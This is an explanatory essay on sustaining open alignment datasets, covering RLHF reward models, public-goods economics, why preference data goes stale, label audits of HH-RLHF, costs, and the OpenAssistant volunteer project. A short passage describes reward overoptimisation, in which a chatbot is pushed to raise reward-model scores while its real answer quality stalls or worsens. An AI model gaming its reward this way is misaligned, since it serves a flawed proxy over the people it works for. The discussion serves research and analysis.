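# Sustaining open alignment datasets as a public good

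## Alignment data as a public good

Alignment data is any data that developers use to train or test an AI model's behaviour, and most of it consists of people's judgments of a model's answers. The companies behind the best-known chatbots collect large amounts of it and keep most of it to themselves. Universities, volunteers, a few companies and at least one government have published open alignment datasets, which anyone can use. Most of these have received little work since their release, although such data goes out of date as models change. Whether a community can keep feedback data current, correct and open for many years is partly a technical question but mostly one of labour, money and control, and economists have long studied questions of that kind.

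### From a comparison to a trained model

The most common kind of alignment data is preference data, in which a person says which of two or more answers is better. A record typically holds little more than a question, two answers and a mark showing which is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which a user asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant apologises, admits that it does not know and suggests a Google search. The other answer is a fluent account of the Electoral College that cites a government website, but its numbers are wrong. For instance, it puts the total number of electors at 270, when the total is 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The researchers marked the unhelpful but honest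 answer as the better one.

Anthropic's researchers wrote that example by hand, as a test. For training data, they hired crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to chat with the company's models about whatever they liked. At each turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. The researchers found that roughly twenty workers had produced about 80% of the data.

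Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. To predict those preferences, developers train a second model, called a reward model, on preference data. The reward model takes in a conversation and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Training adjusts it until the answers that people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. If two scores differ by Δ, the predicted probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

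The chatbot then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm changes the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads the answers at this stage, so the chatbot picks up whatever the reward model learned from the comparisons, good or bad. For example, Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. On the election question, their reward models scored the wrong answer well above the honest one.

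### The proposal of 2022

Anthropic let the crowdworkers use their common sense to decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Bai and colleagues thought this was enough for testing a training technique, but said researchers alone should not decide how AI systems in public use ought to behave. They outlined an alternative near the end of the paper, under the heading "Alignment Data as a Public Good".

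The researchers argued that hardly anyone outside research could have gathered useful alignment data before laboratories settled what form it should take. By 2022 several laboratories had arrived at much the same method, the ranked comparison, which gave outsiders a format to work in. An independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could use it to build a very high-quality dataset of human preferences, and a new governance structure could give a larger part of society a say in how the data was created and curated. At the time, private companies made these choices out of public view, under structures that gave power to people with a financial stake. Developers might train and test their models on the dataset, and it might even begin to set standards for behaviour. The researchers called all this "just one speculative possibility".

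They were firmer about commerce. They feared that tying alignment to "commercial moats", which protect a company from its competitors, would make AI as a whole less safe, since each organisation would keep its knowledge to itself and others could not check its results. They wanted developers to keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share it openly as a "safety commons". The separation matters because a company that builds its dataset from customers' conversations can always decline to publish it on privacy grounds. Data that paid workers produce for the purpose avoids most of that difficulty.

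Bai and colleagues grant that language models can do harm, but they are too quick to say that no such argument applies to alignment data. A page later, they point out that anyone who can optimise a model to be harmless can reverse the sign of the reward and get a harmful one. (This once happened by accident, when researchers training the early language model GPT-2 missed a sign error.) Their own harmfulness comparisons also consist of conversations in which workers tried to elicit bad behaviour. The case for openness still holds, but the independent body would have to keep judging what it could safely release.

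The proposal's larger gap is that it doesn't say who would pay for such a body, or for how long. The commons has been slow to develop. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Commercial secrecy is one plausible reason. Lambert's account of how teams buy this data suggests two more, that the data is expensive and that standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish it.

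### What kind of good a dataset is

In economics, a public good is something that is hard to keep anyone from using and that one person's use does not use up. Economists now call the second property non-rivalry. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition contained only non-rivalry, and Richard Musgrave first combined it with the impossibility of exclusion in a single definition in a 1969 paper, though textbooks usually credit the idea to Samuelson.

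Datasets are non-rival because a thousand laboratories can train on the same comparisons without using them up. Test data is a partial exception, since a test stops being useful once developers train on the answers. Whether a dataset is excludable depends on its publisher. A publisher can restrict access by keeping the file on a private server behind a contract, but gives up that power by putting it online under an open licence. An alignment dataset is therefore a public good only if someone chooses to make it one, and that choice has to be made again for each new version.

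Two other kinds of goods are easy to confuse with public goods. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is also hard to keep people out of, but use can exhaust it. A club good, like a public good, isn't depleted by use, but its owners can exclude non-members.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: a fishery, a groundwater basin | Public good: an openly licensed dataset |
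| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: an hour of an annotator's paid time | Club good: a dataset for paying members only |

Running alignment datasets as clubs would let fees pay for the work, but a fee that shuts out a graduate student wastes a benefit that could be provided at no extra cost. Samuelson, as Desmarais-Tremblay reports, objected that exclusion is often wrong even where it is possible. If an extra hour of listening to the radio costs society nothing, a charge that deters the listener loses some enjoyment and saves nothing. Musgrave eventually came to agree, using the example of a toll on an uncrowded bridge. Datasets, like bridges, still need money for upkeep, which Musgrave and Samuelson could look to the state to provide, but most open datasets have no tax funding.

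The economist James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, describes the pure case as one in which further consumers add no cost. Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, but maintaining it requires continued spending on new collection, correction, removal of harmful or private items, documentation and hosting. New collection is the expensive part. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 for weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and warns buyers to expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. The vendors are short of people. They book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead and favour customers with big budgets or famous names. Many teams new to the field give up on human data and use AI feedback, preference judgments made by an AI model instead of a person.

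Open alignment datasets are short of upkeep. Extra users don't harm a dataset, but they only improve it if some of them contribute.

### Free-riding, with numbers

Free-riding means benefiting from a shared good without contributing to its cost. Musgrave explained the logic in a 1939 footnote, which Desmarais-Tremblay considers the first clear statement of it in English. When many people pay for a service, any one of them can gain by paying less, because the service will not noticeably shrink. If they all do this, it will. Some economists of the time regarded such people as a "pathological group". A generation later, economists ordinarily assumed that rational people would free-ride, and in 1965 Mancur Olson extended the argument to collective action of every kind.

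Suppose twenty organisations use an open preference dataset that costs $1 million a year to keep up to date, and each gains $200,000 a year from the updates. Together they gain $4 million, four times the cost, so the updates are worth funding. But an organisation that paid for them alone would spend $1 million to gain $200,000, so none would do it.

Suppose a dataset costs 10 and is worth 2 to each of its twenty users. If all twenty split the cost equally, each pays 0.5 and ends up 1.5 ahead. But every user has an incentive not to pay, because one who holds back while the other nineteen pay ends up 2 ahead, and the others' shares rise only from 0.5 to about 0.53. A smaller group could also fund the dataset: six users would pay about 1.67 each and still gain a little. Yet each of the six would rather be among the fourteen who pay nothing, and if one drops out, the remaining five pay 2 each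 and gain nothing.

If one of the twenty is a large company that gains 12 from the refresh, while the others still gain 2 each, the company pays the whole 10 and is 2 ahead. The other nineteen gain 38 in total without paying anything. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", because it gets the good without its members having to organise or agree on anything.

This arrangement serves the small users well while it lasts, but they depend on one company continuing to pay. If the company's gain from a refresh falls from 12 to 9, perhaps because it has started to collect feedback from its own customers, it will no longer pay the cost of 10, and a refresh still worth 47 to the whole group will not happen. Even a willing sponsor funds only as much as suits itself. A second refresh in the same year might cost another 10 and bring 6 to the company and 1 to each of the others. The company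 will not pay for it, even though it is worth 25 to the group. The company will also tend to choose the languages and tasks that its own products need. And if it would gain 15 from a refresh that competitors cannot see, against 12 from an open one, it has a reason to close the next version.

When an organisation closes a dataset it has paid for from the start, users are disappointed to lose what was in effect a gift. It is worse when a company gains control over the access terms, direction or data of a project that a community built, which is known as corporate capture. Copies already released under an open licence stay open, but the community loses the upkeep, and as the old copies age, that loss may grow to nearly all of the dataset's value.

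### Communities that govern what they share

Olson's reasoning seems to leave only compulsion or a large, generous contributor, at least for large groups. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found this too pessimistic. She and her colleagues studied fisheries, irrigation systems and forests in many countries, and found that many groups of users had solved the problem themselves by making rules about who could take what, monitoring one another and punishing rule-breakers. They did not always succeed, and people who did not know one another and could not talk behaved much as the pessimistic theory predicts.

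Her cases apply only partly to datasets. She studied resources that use can exhaust, which communities could ration. Farmers who share a canal can threaten to give less water to a neighbour who skips the yearly cleaning. The people behind an open dataset can't withhold the data in this way, because the licence has already given it to everyone, including companies that will never label a single answer. They can still make rules about the work itself, such as who may change the data, how to settle disputes over a label, and what consent contributors give. A digital commons is a digital resource that a community produces and governs under shared rules. Those rules distinguish it from a file that a company has put online for free, which may still be a public good.

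The legal scholar Yochai Benkler gave the best-known account of why people would do such work. In the early 2000s, he used the Linux operating system and Wikipedia to describe what he called commons-based peer production, in which contributors choose their own tasks without relying on wages or a manager's orders. Their reasons range from enjoyment to reputation. In his account, this works when a project divides into many independent pieces, some of the pieces are small enough that people need little motivation to do them, and checking and combining the contributions takes little effort.

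Preference data fits part of this description very well. A comparison can take a minute, and it does not depend on anyone else's. But comparisons are harder to check than software, which often fails a test when it is faulty. Two sensible people can disagree about which answer is better, and Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Much of the upkeep is also hard to split into small tasks. Somebody has to keep the servers running, answer requests to delete personal information and decide what a new version should contain. This work falls to maintainers, the people responsible for the upkeep of a shared project, and even a large number of occasional contributors does not replace them.

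The prospects of any open dataset depend on who does the work and whether it is their job or their spare time, who pays and what they get in return, who decides on the licence, the contents and the next release, and what happens to the data when one of these people or organisations leaves. The dataset's download page rarely includes this information.

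## Why preference datasets go out of date and what upkeep involves

Preference datasets go out of date because models change. The record of which answer a worker preferred in 2022 is still accurate, but today's models write answers quite unlike the ones that worker read. A reward model trained on the old comparisons therefore has little basis for scoring the new answers.

### How a fixed dataset loses value

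Preference data begins to go out of date within a single training run, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains. The reward model learns only from answers that a starting model wrote before reinforcement learning began. Each update makes the chatbot's answers more different from those, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Training still pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, so the average score keeps rising while the answers, as a person would rate them, stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

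Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's answers does not solve the problem. A reward model approximates human judgment, and it is most accurate on the kinds of answers it was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues show mathematically that, even with unlimited comparisons of the old answers, the reward model that best fits the old answers is generally not the one that best fits the later answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which keeps the reward model's scores more reliable but limits how much the chatbot can change.

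A developer who trains a 2026 model on comparisons from 2022 has this problem from the first step, because a different and much weaker model wrote the answers. The obvious remedy is on-policy data, which is preference data collected on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert lists the need for on-policy data and the cost and complexity of collection as the two main challenges with preference data.

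### The evidence for fresh comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches while training five successive versions of its chatbot. Before each new round of training, workers compared answers from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar kinds of answers. The report does not measure that decline directly, but it tests outside reward models on Meta's data. One from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, picked the answer that Meta's workers found more helpful in 53.8% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Meta's own model reached 63.2%. Meta's workers also followed different instructions, which probably explains part of the gap.

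By the following year, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta was training its reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but using only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The clearest measurements come from a later Meta product, a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained four reward models in late 2024, each on all the comparisons available at the time, and tested every model on every batch of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model agreed with the annotator.

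| Reward model's data ends | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **23 September** | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| **18 October** | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| **18 November** | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| **29 December** | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model scored 15 points lower on a batch dated less than four weeks after its own. These figures are for saved conversations. When annotators chatted with the model live, the September model fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. The batches also differed in what users talked about and what the product could do, so changes in the answers don't explain the whole drop. The bottom row shows that adding new batches did not reduce accuracy on old ones, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the annotators' instructions nearly constant.

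Lambert cites *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that on-policy data matters. The researchers trained the same chatbot with 17 different reward models. The chatbot initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that shared its starting model and training prompts raised that average to around 60, whether they scored moderately or very well on the researchers' own benchmark. Reward models with a different starting model or different prompts did much worse, and some of the benchmark's top scorers hardly helped. The match between reward model and chatbot clearly matters, but the experiment supports the case for fresh comparisons only indirectly, because it did not vary the age of the human judgments.

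*CroCo* (2026) varied only the source of the answers used in preference training. Training a language model on its own answers beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. Training it on answers from another, smaller model never produced a gain of more than 1.7 points, and often produced no gain.

### When old comparisons still work

An old open dataset can still give a new developer a good start, because fresh data is not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models either on existing answers from an open dataset or on their own new ones, and used the same automatic judge to pick the better answer in both cases. Llama 3 gained 9.5 points on a standard chat test from its own answers and 3.1 from the existing ones. Zephyr, which had not yet had any preference training, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the existing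 ones. After that first round on existing answers, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from its own answers, compared with 3.0 from more of the existing ones. The researchers conclude that a model needs varied examples early on, which its own answers do not supply, and high-quality ones later.

Better training methods can also recover some of the value of old preference data. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) used Amazon's large stock of human corrections to the output of old translation systems to train a much stronger model. The corrected translations were mostly worse than what the new model wrote unaided, but better on a few points such as house style. Training on them with standard DPO brought no improvement. The paper's method makes both the uncorrected and corrected translations less likely, the uncorrected ones more so, while keeping the model close to its own translation.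 It raised the share of passages that passed all seven quality checks by 14.9 points for English to Hindi and 4.6 points for English to Turkish. Professional translators put the Hindi gain at 13.8 points, though they also found a small loss of accuracy.

Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons instead. If the current chatbot is three times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts six times as much. In practice they flattened these weights heavily because extreme weights make training unstable. On a summarising task, the share of summaries that beat a reference version rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as scored by a large reward model in place of human judges. A further test suggests that about two thirds of the improvement came from a separate change, measuring the penalty from the latest chatbot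 instead of the starting model. The method also requires knowing how likely the original model was to write each answer. A dataset's publisher can make that possible by recording which model wrote each answer, but the model must also remain available.

On-policy data works poorly as a public good. Fresh comparisons of answers from one company's model are on-policy for that company but off-policy for nearly everyone else, so an open dataset can never be current for all its users at once. This gives a company one more reason to buy its own data and leave others to maintain the shared dataset. Maintainers could collect answers from a changing pool of popular open models, which would keep the data reasonably close to the answers of the models many users train.

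### What lasts longer

Prompts last longer than comparisons, because a developer can put an old question to a new model and have someone judge the new answers. But prompts eventually go out of date too. As Llama 3 improved, Meta had to make its prompts more complex to find the model's weak spots. Example answers written by people also stay useful for a fairly long time. Lambert notes that they don't have to meet the on-policy requirement, because developers use them at an earlier stage of training and they involve no comparison.

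Preference labels should stay useful for longer if they include a reason, because a reason such as "the cited link does not work" can apply to any model's answer, while "answer B is better" applies only to one pair. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which gathered 40 million existing pairs, mostly from more than 40 public sources. They annotated the pairs used in the first stage with the type of task, how controversial it was, what the user wanted and how to judge it. After checking and relabelling, they kept 26 million pairs, and one of the reward models trained on them took first place in Malik and colleagues' ranking. Much of the old data was evidently still useful after being judged again, though the experiment does not show how much the notes contributed.

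Test sets become useless for other reasons, either because models reach the top of the scale or because developers tune their models to the test. Both seem to have happened to the first RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models from 2024. Liu and colleagues found that a rise in score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably mean better results elsewhere, and that 16 of the top 20 entries shared a base model or had very similar training data. Malik and colleagues built its successor largely from unpublished user questions, with four answers to choose from instead of two, and leading models scored about 20 points lower. Changes in taste won't affect the many questions whose answers are right or wrong, but the test will need replacing once models score near the top of its scale.

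### Correcting labels

Outside researchers have several times audited HH-RLHF, the public release of the crowdworker comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the answers that workers had judged the less harmful of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a usable answer, and 43.7% were harmful.

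A harmful answer marked as preferred is not necessarily a labelling mistake. The workers had to choose between two answers, and often both were bad. Later users may wrongly take "less harmful" to mean "harmless". Adding a field that records whether each answer is safe would fix that, but switching the labels would not. Workers recorded this for Llama 2's safety data, and in 35% of the pairs neither answer was safe.

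In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched HH-RLHF automatically for actual mistakes. For each of its 160,800 training pairs, they gave a language model similar pairs from the dataset, one at a time, and measured whether each example made the worker's choice look more or less likely. They sent the 8,500 oddest cases to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with the neighbouring pair that conflicted with it most. Gemini classed 3,873 records as flawed, including some in which a worker had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. The same procedure found 191 errors in the test portion. The initial scoring took less than ten GPU-hours, so this part of upkeep needs little compute. After repairs to the training data, accuracy on the original test set rose only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%.

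No person checked Gemini's judgments. When Song and colleagues ran the test pairs through two other AI models, all three models agreed on only 48% of the pairs, and all three flagged just 38 as errors. Estimates of the share of bad labels also vary widely. Gemini flagged about 15% of a random sample of training records as mislabelled, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 38.97%. The second figure is close to the 37% of cases in which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers, and it may well include much honest disagreement. A clean-up that treats every unusual choice as an error would remove minority opinions along with the mistakes.

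Some repairs are uncontroversial. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of HH-RLHF that leaves out pairs with an empty answer or two identical answers. It also leaves out "toxic" and "vague" pairs, which requires the maintainer to make a judgment. A shared dataset needs a rule about who makes such decisions and a public log of the changes.

### Removing material and tracing copies

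Maintainers have to remove some items, however useful they are for training. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a collection of links to more than five billion captioned images that developers used to train image generators. Chehbouni and colleagues recount that it went offline after a researcher discovered in 2023 that it contained child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit that published it, worked with child-protection organisations to find and remove the links, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The repair took about eight months and could not fix copies people had already downloaded.

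People type private things into chatbots, and these can end up in preference datasets. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, which accompanied 33,000 conversations from a public website for comparing chatbots, says only that the group tried to remove conversations containing personal information. With that many conversations, some were probably missed, so users need a way to report them and someone has to respond to the reports.

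A dataset can stay in use after its creators withdraw it. In 2021 Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan followed several datasets of images of people through about a thousand research papers. They found that researchers kept using two of the datasets after the creators had taken them down, partly through copies and partly through new datasets that others had derived from the originals.

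Preference data spreads in much the same way. Chehbouni and colleagues report that developers had used HH-RLHF to train more than 200 models by 2024, and large collections such as the one used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 include many smaller datasets. Corrections spread slowly. In 2026, Song and colleagues were still auditing the original HH-RLHF, two years after the cleaned version appeared. A maintainer cannot withdraw old copies, but can number the versions, keep a list of known derivatives, and announce what each new version leaves out and why.

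### What new data costs

Lambert puts the cost of a small six-week contract at $500,000, but large companies spend much more. LMSYS cites an outside estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, which is a little under $6 for each of 1.4 million comparisons. At that price, replacing HH-RLHF's training pairs once would cost roughly $900,000, and the six-week contract would buy fewer than 90,000 comparisons. These calculations are rough and rely on a 2023 estimate, and specialists in mathematics or medicine would cost more.

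Vendors' standard contracts often forbid publication, so an open project has to negotiate an exception before it signs. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

A buyer who can't train on each weekly batch as soon as it arrives will notice faults too late to change the instructions. Data that doesn't fit into a working training process often goes stale before anyone uses it. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model. A large company can absorb that loss, but one bad contract might use up a small foundation's budget for the year.

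### Whether AI feedback makes human data unnecessary

An AI judge can compare a new model's answers on the day the model is released, and it costs far less than a human worker. For much of mathematics and programming, software can check the answer without a judge. If these methods were enough, nobody would have to maintain human preference data, and most of the funding problem would disappear.

There is good evidence for the objection. In 2023 LMSYS found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges, mostly graduate students with knowledge of the subject, more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. In the same year Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one summarising model on human preferences and another on AI preferences, and readers liked their summaries about equally. Mixtures may do better still. In 2024 Lester James Miranda and colleagues at the Allen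 Institute for AI sent people the comparisons where human judgment was likely to help most and sent the rest to an AI judge. They found that this gave better reward models than either source alone.

Liu and colleagues combined human and AI labelling on a much larger scale. Over eight rounds, human annotators checked a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools. AI judges then labelled similar pairs, using the human decisions as examples, and the researchers chose which pairs to label next based on the reward model's mistakes. After about a million pairs, automatic methods sorted the remaining tens of millions without human help. AI can clearly supply most of the volume, though in this case it followed a standard set by people. When the researchers tested the parts of the process separately, they found that the human annotation mattered.

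On contested questions, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion or religion, a single verdict from an AI judge does not show how many people would accept it or who would object, even if it perfectly predicts the majority's choice. Automatic checks cannot show this either, and test designers tend to avoid such questions. Malik and colleagues, for example, kept the safety part of their benchmark conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. Only people can provide information about these disagreements, and it is more useful if the dataset records something about who they were.

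Preference datasets can also be weak in particular languages. Meta's reward model for its social chatbot favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi, so the company had to collect extra comparisons to correct it. These comparisons and other new training data cut the rate of replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test. Meta had good reason to fix the fault because Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but speakers of a small language may have neither a reliable AI judge nor a company that would notice the problem.

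People also have to check the automated judges. In Amazon's translation project, the AI judge and the professional translators agreed that the Hindi had become more fluent, but the judge put the gain at 16.5 points and the translators, on a smaller sample, put it at 37.3. Meta found a worse mismatch with the twelfth version of its social chatbot. One of its reward models preferred the new version's answers 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, but in a live trial the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Engagement is a poor measure of whether an answer is good, but without real users Meta would have had only the reward models' scores. Such checks need far fewer human judgments than training does, but the judgments have to be new, because a judge that did well on last year's answers may do badly on this year's.

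## OpenAssistant: a volunteer dataset that closed within a year

OpenAssistant was a volunteer attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, starting with the human feedback such a chatbot needs. More than 13,500 people contributed to its dataset without pay in 2023. The organisers announced the project's end that October, about ten months after it began. They published the second and final version of the data in December, and it has not changed since.

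### From a chat server to a first release

The project started in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, The Decoder reported. On an early planning page, LAION's *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, the organisers described themselves as communities around two Discord chat servers. One belonged to LAION and the other to Yannic Kilcher, who makes popular YouTube videos about machine-learning research. Hahn's *OpenAssistant* names Kilcher and the developer Andreas Köpf as the driving force.

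The organisers' plan, a copy of which is kept by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, followed a method that OpenAI had published earlier that year. Volunteers would first write more than 50,000 prompts with answers, and the team would train a model on them. The model would then write several answers to each prompt, volunteers would rank these, and the rankings would train a reward model for RLHF. The team would then repeat the ranking step with the improved model, so the organisers intended from the start to keep collecting on-policy data.

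LAION's documentation for OpenAssistant lists among its principles the need to get a first version out "while we still have momentum".

Volunteers were writing messages by mid-January 2023. On 15 April, in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, Kilcher (2023) announced a dataset of more than 600,000 "data points", now known as oasst1. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that it contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 461,292 quality ratings and 10,968 complete conversation trees. Volunteers wrote all but 8,576 of the messages and completed over 625,000 tasks in total, which would have cost over $625,000 even at one dollar a task.

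### How a conversation tree grew

A conversation tree starts with a single prompt. Several volunteers answer it independently, others write follow-up questions to those answers, and so on. Any path from the first prompt down through the tree is a conversation that a model can learn from. Each task on the website added one message or one judgment, so nobody had to write a whole conversation, and a volunteer who left after five minutes had still contributed something useful. Dividing the work into such small tasks is close to what Benkler thought peer production needs.

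Writing prompts was so popular that the team had to ration it, and they used a lottery to choose which prompts would receive answers. Writing answers as the assistant took more effort, often including some research, but it earned more points and many volunteers enjoyed it most.

Most of the work was checking. Under the settings in use by the time of the paper, three volunteers reviewed every opening prompt and every reply. They marked spam, personal information, hate speech, sexual content and messages in the wrong language, and could also rate qualities such as creativity and politeness. If a prompt failed this review, its tree ended. If it passed, the tree grew to a target of about nine messages, which required nine writing tasks and 27 reviews. Volunteers then ranked the competing assistant answers, and each answer had to appear in three rankings. The team counted a tree as complete, and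 recommended it for training, only once it had all its messages and had been through moderation.

Volunteers often ranked the same answers differently, so the team merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure. It counts how many people placed each answer above every other, then accepts the clearest majorities first, skipping any that would create a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A merged ranking of three answers gives three preference pairs, and one of four gives six.

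Points and leaderboards encouraged careful work. Volunteers received much of the credit for an answer later, and only if others ranked it highly, and they lost points for spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most reports and negative labels. The team searched for phrases typical of ChatGPT and banned people who pasted in its answers, but expected to have missed some. By the last release, reviewers and moderators had rejected 19,296 of 208,584 messages, about 9%, according to OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*. Many of these were honest mistakes, such as a wrong language tag, but they still took up volunteers' time.

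The original plan was for volunteers to rank a model's answers, but they mostly ranked answers by other volunteers. The team was already collecting these rankings for quality control. As preference data, oasst1 was therefore off-policy for every model from its release. RLHF did not improve the project's models as consistently as it had improved OpenAI's, and Köpf and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the rankings were mostly of human answers. They planned to collect rankings of their own models' answers later. The volunteers' answers have stayed more useful than the rankings, as example answers generally do.

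### Who did the work

Volunteers completed about 46 tasks each on average, but a small number of "power users" contributed a large part of the dataset. Köpf and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents those people's values and interests. Paid work can be just as uneven. About twenty workers produced most of Anthropic's comparisons. But a company can hire a replacement when a productive worker leaves, while a volunteer project can't count on finding one.

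The team advertised a survey of contributors on Discord and got 270 replies, from about 2% of the volunteers. Of those who replied, 89.1% were men and the median age was 26, though the figures for all volunteers could be rather different. More than 95% of respondents were glad they had taken part, and about 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before. About 41% found the tasks repetitive. People who had already lost interest were unlikely to see the survey, so it is a poor guide to why volunteers left.

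English and Spanish account for 64% of the messages in the final release. The project started in an English-speaking community, and Spanish was well represented because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised it. Smaller language groups had trouble finishing their trees. Volunteers wrote 1,635 messages in Korean, but only 24 of these belong to finished trees, compared with about three quarters of the English messages. Hindi has 14 messages, none of them in a finished tree. A tree needs enough speakers of its language to answer, review and rank, which a few enthusiasts can't do alone.

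### Why the organisers stopped

Kilcher announced the end of OpenAssistant in a video on 24 October 2023. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the organisers "declared victory" because other teams had used the dataset in training, and admitted that they could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and moderation teams.

Some users were angry, mainly about the team's earlier silence. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a complaint on the project's GitHub page, JuliaBonita argued that the team had promised a revolution and then stopped explaining itself, apart from notices on Discord that few supporters would see. JuliaBonita blamed the project's leaders and argued that money would have followed if they had communicated better. A volunteer replied that projects like this are hard and expensive to fund and that everyone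 involved had a job and a life to attend to.

In a more specific reply, a writer speaking for the founding team said that all the founders had other obligations, such as jobs and companies, and that there was a "lack of qualified volunteers" to contribute or take over management. The writer invited anyone who wanted to revive the project to get in touch.

This explanation is more convincing than the complaint about leadership. Better communication might have brought in more labellers, but the project was short of maintainers who could run servers and manage moderators. Köpf and colleagues thank several companies for computing power and software, but mention no grant for staff.

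Besides collecting data, the project offered a free public chatbot, which added to its burden because it needed expensive hardware whenever anyone used it. Stability AI and Hugging Face donated the computing for the chatbot. The organisers did not publish separate costs for the chatbot and data collection, so it is hard to know whether a project that only collected data could have afforded to continue.

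### What happened to the data

Data collection continued until early November. OpenAssistant published *oasst2* (2023), which includes the earlier data, on 24 December, two months after the closing announcement.

| | oasst1 (April 2023) | oasst2 (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| **All messages** | 161,443 | 208,584 |
| **All trees** | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| **Finished trees** | 10,968 | 13,854 |
| **Prompts still waiting in the lottery** | 52,159 | 44,550 |

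Volunteers added about 1,800 messages a day in the three months before the first release, and about 230 a day in the nearly seven months after it. The later work was well directed, since most of it went into completing existing conversation trees. Even so, 63% of the trees in the final version are prompts that were never drawn in the lottery that selected which prompts to develop into conversations.

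Public attention fell at about the same time. Star History's *LAION-AI/Open-Assistant* lists 28 days when the project trended on GitHub, 25 of them before the end of April 2023. One of the other three was 26 October, just after the closing announcement.

Other developers used the data. In May 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington trained their Guanaco chatbots on 9,846 of its best-rated conversations. They found that this small set produced better chatbots than a far larger collection of ordinary language tasks. Someone else published a filtered version, *Chat Fine-tuning Dataset*, for training models to chat. OpenAssistant's own models were less successful. A host of the podcast Latent Space said that they had not caught on, and blamed this on the use of volunteers, because people who visit a special website to give feedback are not typical users. Guanaco's success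 suggests that the data was at least good enough to build on, though it doesn't show that the volunteers were typical users.

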